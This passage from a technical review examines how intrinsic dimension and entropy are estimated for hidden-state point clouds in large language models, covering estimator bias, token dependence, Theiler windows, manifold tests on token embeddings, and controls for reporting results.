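Pooled tokens don't show the same deep valley. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured effective rank on 16 million tokens in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. It rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then levelled off, with a modest dip only in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A deep valley should have appeared if the first token of each sequence had been included with its vector at full length. Lombardo and colleagues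 don't explain how they treated first tokens, so this only suggests that the other tokens stay spread out.

### The same layer by different measures

A long first vector hardly affects the TwoNN estimate of a within-sequence cloud's intrinsic dimension. The vector is too far away to be a near neighbour of any other token, and its two nearest neighbours are both about 1,000 units away. The logarithm of the ratio of those two distances, which TwoNN adds to a sum over tokens, is therefore close to 0. Including the first token would change an estimate of 10 to about 10.01.

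This explains how one layer can look both compressed and high-dimensional. In Llama 3 8B, the within-sequence dimension peaks around layer 10, where prompt entropy is close to zero. Both measures are computed from all the tokens of a prompt, so the disagreement comes from the measures rather than the choice of point cloud.

A last-token cloud normally avoids the problem, because it doesn't contain the first token of any prompt longer than one token. Short texts that end at their first full stop could be an exception, because in a model such as Llama 2 7B the vector for that full stop can also have huge values. All the last-token vectors would then share one dominant direction, and the entropy would be very low even if the texts differed in many ways.

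In a mean-pooled cloud, the long vector is part of every average. Averaging over 1,024 tokens reduces its length from 1,000 to about 1, while the other tokens in the example together contribute a vector of length only 0.03. Since the long vector is nearly the same in every prompt, it shifts all the averages by about the same amount, which barely changes the distances between them and leaves intrinsic dimension almost unaffected. Dataset entropy, as Skean and colleagues define it, doesn't subtract the mean, so the shift can largely determine its value.

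Subtracting the mean would remove the shift only if all the prompts had the same length. The long vector contributes about 34 times as much to the average of a 30-token prompt as to the average of a 1,024-token prompt. Prompts of different lengths would therefore spread out along one direction, whatever their content.

Researchers have also applied these measures to true last-token clouds. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses the last layer, and *Logic Before Language* (2026) measures every layer on 15,000 web texts. A fair comparison would compute the same quantity for within-sequence clouds in the same models, after removing the very long vectors from both.

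The best clue so far comes from disordered text. Lee and colleagues found that scrambling words raised the linear dimension of last-token clouds, and Skean and colleagues found that replacing tokens with random ones raised prompt entropy in Pythia-410M, especially in the early layers. Disorder thus seems to increase the overall spread of both the last-token cloud and the cloud of tokens within a prompt, even though it moves their intrinsic dimensions in opposite directions. However, the two experiments used different measures and kinds of disorder, and random replacement also makes the vocabulary more varied.

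## Could the difference be an artefact of measurement?

TwoNN and GRIDE assume that the points in each neighbourhood are independent draws with an even density. If that holds for one cloud and fails for the other, part of the gap between about 40 dimensions and about 10 could come from the estimator, and so could the opposite effects of shuffling.

### Sample size and neighbourhood size

Neighbour-based estimators tend to underestimate the dimension of high-dimensional clouds, because no practical sample can fill the space. Going from 1,024 points to 10,000 shortens the typical distance to the nearest neighbour by about 20% in 10 dimensions, but by less than 6% in 40. Neighbours in a 40-dimensional cloud are therefore always far away, and a ball large enough to reach them extends past the cloud's edge, where there are no points. The number of points inside the ball then grows more slowly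 with the radius than the formula assumes, which lowers the estimate.

This bias seems unlikely to explain why within-sequence clouds have a lower dimension than the last-token clouds of Cheng and colleagues. Within-sequence clouds have about a tenth as many points, but the bias depends on the share of the cloud inside each neighbourhood, and the two main papers used similar shares. A neighbourhood that extends to the fourth neighbour among 1,024 points contains 0.4% of the cloud, and one that extends to the sixty-fourth among 10,000 contains 0.6%.

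If a cloud has a true dimension of 40 and its points follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in every direction, a rough calculation suggests that GRIDE would return about 25 with either paper's settings. For a true dimension of 10, it would return about 9. Real clouds aren't Gaussian, so these figures can't be used to correct the published ones. But they suggest that differences in sample size and scale alone wouldn't produce estimates of 40 in one study and 10 in the other from the same true dimension. The true gap may even be larger than the published one, because GRIDE underestimates the higher dimension more.

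The correlation dimension has a stricter limit. *Qualitative dynamics of wavepackets in turbulent jets* (2016) gives it as 2 log₁₀ N for an estimate made over a tenfold range of distances, which is about 6 for 1,024 points and 8 for 10,000. TwoNN and GRIDE can return higher values because they compare distances that differ by much less than a factor of ten, but each estimate therefore covers only a narrow range of scales.

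Measuring at a single scale is therefore not enough. When Cheng and colleagues halved or doubled their chosen neighbourhood size, the curves kept their shape and the values changed very little. They chose the size separately for ordinary and shuffled text, and neither consistently got the larger one. Shuffled text got a larger neighbourhood in six of the fifteen combinations of model and text collection, a smaller one in six and the same size in three.

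The scale analysis for within-sequence clouds is less thorough. Viswanathan and colleagues tried range scalings from 2 to 256 on one prompt and settled on 4. They acknowledge that the absolute values can vary with the estimator and the scale, and leave a fuller analysis to later work. Their 20-token test is better evidence that sample size doesn't cause the opposite effects of shuffling. The effects still appeared in that test, where the last-token cloud had only about twice as many points as the within-sequence cloud.

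### Is the density even?

Viswanathan and colleagues checked the density directly in Llama 3 8B by enlarging the neighbourhood around each token until the density was no longer consistent with a constant. For six prompts, the typical neighbourhood reached about 20 tokens in every layer. GRIDE at range scaling 4 uses only the nearest four tokens, well within this limit.

This is encouraging, but six prompts are few, and a small neighbourhood contains too few points to reveal a modest change in density. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report the same check for shuffled text, where the density might behave differently. Cheng and colleagues don't report it for last-token clouds either, but their estimates are stable across scales. This is indirect evidence of even density, since uneven density would usually make the estimates change with scale.

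A second check uses the plot to which TwoNN fits a line. Plotting −log(1 − F) against log(r₂/r₁), where F is the share of points with a smaller ratio, should give a straight line of slope d. Viswanathan and colleagues found a good linear fit in all layers for one prompt. When they repeated the plot with neighbours 2 and 4, the scale used for their main results, the points didn't form a line. They conclude that this scale needs a more sophisticated test.

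The missing line looks like a failure of the assumption, but GRIDE doesn't predict a line at that scale. For neighbours 2 and 4, its formula gives

1 − F(μ) = 3μ^(−2d) − 2μ^(−3d)

On the same plot, this is a curve whose slope starts at 0 and approaches 2d. In a perfectly even 10-dimensional cloud, the average slope would be about 8 for log ratios between 0 and 0.05, about 15 between 0.05 and 0.1, and about 19 between 0.2 and 0.3. A bend alone is therefore not evidence against an even cloud or the estimator. To test them, one can check whether the observed ratios follow this particular curve, or plot neighbours 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. Those two plots should be straight, with slopes of 2d and 3d for the same value of d.

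Viswanathan and colleagues also got similar results from two other estimators, ESS with 10 neighbours and the tight local estimator (TLE), which uses all the distances within a group of 20. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one formula or on using exactly four neighbours. The agreement is weaker evidence that the density is even, because all three estimators rely on that assumption and could err in the same direction.

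High-dimensional clouds may also contain hubs, points near the centre that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) reports that such a hub raises the estimated dimension of a model's table of token embeddings. Hubs become more common as dimension grows, so they might affect last-token clouds more than within-sequence clouds, which would widen the gap between their estimated dimensions. But this result is for the fixed embedding table, and hidden states may not have a similar hub.

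### When tokens form a path

The two clouds differ most in how independent their points are. Cheng and colleagues drew their Pile excerpts from 10,000 documents, so each cloud of 10,000 points has on average one excerpt per document. In a within-sequence cloud, every token comes from the same document, and two adjacent tokens have almost the same context. Their representations may be close together for that reason alone.

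Researchers who study physical systems over time have long had this problem. *Evidence for chaotic behaviour in pulsar spin-down rates* (2012) describes a system's successive states as a one-dimensional path across a surface of higher dimension. Neighbours from the same stretch of path give the dimension of the path, while neighbours from separate visits to the same region give the dimension of the surface. *Using Curvature to Select the Time Lag for Delay Reconstruction* (2020) points out that the correlation dimension comes out as 1 when all the neighbours are adjacent in time.

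TwoNN can also err in the other direction. On a straight path with equal steps, a point's two nearest neighbours are the points before and after it, at the same distance, so every log ratio of the two distances is 0 and the estimate is infinite. If the step lengths vary by about 10%, the average log ratio is about 0.11 and the estimate is about 9. A one-dimensional path could thus produce an estimate similar to the published ones for within-sequence clouds.

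At range scaling 4, GRIDE compares points one step away with points two steps away, so it would return about 1.2 for such a path. Viswanathan and colleagues report values of around 10 at that scale, so their clouds can't be simple paths.

Hidden states also seem to vary too much between tokens for that. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked the distance between two initially similar runs of a reasoning model as they drifted apart. The distance fluctuated strongly from token to token and became smoother when each point covered a longer window of tokens. The paper concludes that one token's hidden state mainly encodes information local to that token.

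Slower forms of dependence are still possible. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes correlations between activations at different positions to underlying variables that persist through the text. For example, a topic that lasts for a paragraph could bring the activations of tokens 50 positions apart close together.

### Excluding nearby tokens

The standard remedy is the Theiler window, which James Theiler proposed in 1986. It ignores any pair of points fewer than w time steps apart. *NoLiTiA* (2021), a software toolbox, suggests setting w to twice the time the signal takes to lose its correlation with itself, while *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* advises only choosing a generous value.

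No study of the intrinsic dimension of hidden states appears to have used such a window. The nearest example, *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), applied a window of 3 to embeddings of model-written text, but it measured how often the text returned to earlier content rather than dimension. In *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024) counted every pair of positions, as they did in their later paper. The dimension they found for English books averaged about 6.4 and rose to 13.0 after shuffling, which might partly reflect the loss of close pairs within a passage.

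Recent studies of reasoning have the same weakness. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pooled up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 mathematics answers and used each token's 20 nearest neighbours. Each token can have up to 29 others from its own answer in the pool, so all 20 of its neighbours might come from that answer.

A window would be most informative for the rise in within-sequence dimension under shuffling. Related words often appear close together in ordinary text, and shuffling scatters them across the document. If the gap in dimension between ordinary and shuffled text narrowed as the window widened, short-range links between tokens would explain part of the rise. If the gap stayed the same, the cause would have to extend over longer distances.

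A window can also introduce an error. *Finite-size occupancy scaling of apparent fractal dimensions in stochastic trajectories* (2026) tested one on a random walk with a true dimension of 2. A random sample of the points gave an estimate of 2.00, but ignoring pairs within 100 steps gave 3.09. On a directly observed path, points close in time can also be neighbours in space, and excluding those pairs changes the object being measured. Hidden states are directly observed too, so researchers should compare the estimate from a window with one from a random sample of tokens.

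A window also can't remove what a whole document has in common, such as its subject. That is part of what the within-sequence cloud is meant to show, so it isn't a measurement error. The window can only separate it from short-range effects.

Dependence between tokens also widens the error bars. The standard error of about 0.3 for a 10-dimensional cloud of 1,024 points is correct only if every token adds new information. If only every twentieth token did, the cloud would have about 51 independent points and the standard error would be about 1.4. This matters for comparisons between individual prompts, but much less for averages over 2,244 documents.

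### Is "manifold" the right word?

Papers on both clouds often call them manifolds. A manifold looks flat at close range and has the same dimension throughout each connected piece. The estimators return a number whether or not a cloud fits this description. If half the points lie on a 5-dimensional piece and half on a 20-dimensional one, TwoNN returns 8, which matches neither piece, because it averages the log ratios over all the points.

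The most direct tests concern the fixed table of token embeddings. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, counted how many other tokens lie within each distance of a given token. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this count is the local dimension. A significant change in slope at short distances is evidence against a smooth manifold of limited curvature.

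They also tested a looser structure called a fiber bundle, which allows the slope to fall with distance but not to rise. Similarly, a rope looks three-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from afar.

| Model | Tokens in table | Reject manifold | Reject fiber bundle, small radius | Reject fiber bundle, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
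| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, but one genuine failure is enough to rule out a smooth manifold. The significance threshold was also one in a thousand, which would produce about 50 false positives among 50,000 tokens without a correction for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, so the result depends on that correction. A rejection can also mean that the surface is smooth but more sharply curved than they assumed. They chose the range of distances for the test by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

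The large variation in local dimension is a more general reason for caution. The earlier paper *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) describes the tables as stratified manifolds, made of pieces with different dimensions. Comparing its medians (here for tokens without digits) with those from 2025 shows how much the choice of distance matters.

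| Model | 2024 median | 2025 median, small radius | 2025 median, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 498 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 10.5 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.6 | 48 | 6 |

The same fixed table in Llemma can appear to have about 11 dimensions or all 4,096.

These results don't transfer directly to hidden states. The table includes fragments that rarely occur in text, and in later layers each row becomes a cloud of points, one for each context. The layers could smooth out irregularities in the table or create new ones. Robinson and colleagues themselves distinguish the table from the representation of a sequence, which the model computes later.

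They prove that irregularities persist into the output of a "generic" transformer under certain conditions. But the theorem concerns the space of all token sequences and allows exceptions, so it doesn't determine the shape of a few thousand hidden states at layer 10. The table's geometry applies directly only at layer 0, and only in models that add no position vector there. Even then, a document that repeats "the" 50 times has 50 identical points, for which a distance ratio is undefined.

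No comparable test seems to exist for either of the two main clouds. Until one does, it is safer to call them "clouds" and to report a dimension as a local estimate at a stated scale.

### Choosing a cloud and reporting the result

| Research question | Suitable cloud |
|---|---|
| In which layers do texts differ by topic, sentiment or task? | Last-token, with a mean-pooled cloud for comparison |
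| How do the tokens of one text vary, and what does attention receive? | Within-sequence |
| Which individual prompts are unusual or hard to predict? | Within-sequence |
| How do models or text collections differ? | Last-token, with matched final tokens |
| How does a longer context change the representation? | Last-token, at several fixed positions |

None of these clouds can show whether the model uses a feature. That requires changing the hidden states and observing the output.

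Five controls would make the published dimensions much easier to compare:

- **Equal sample sizes.** Draw 1,000 points at a time from the larger cloud, and use the same range scaling for both. Otherwise the neighbourhoods cover different shares of the clouds.
- **Fixed position.** Take last tokens from texts of equal length, and report how many different final tokens they contain. For a within-sequence cloud, report the range of positions, since early tokens have little context.
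- **First token removed.** A very long first vector barely affects TwoNN, but it can dominate measures of overall spread. Leaving it out allows both kinds of measure to use the same points.
- **Several scales.** Show the whole curve of estimates, not only the chosen one. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) computed 12 estimates for a cloud of 5,436 captions, doubling the neighbour rank each time.
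- **Nearby tokens excluded.** Repeat the within-sequence estimate while ignoring neighbours within, say, 5, 20 and 100 positions. Ignoring 20 positions on each side removes at most 40 of a token's 1,023 possible neighbours. As a baseline, remove the same number at random, because any removal makes the neighbourhood wider.
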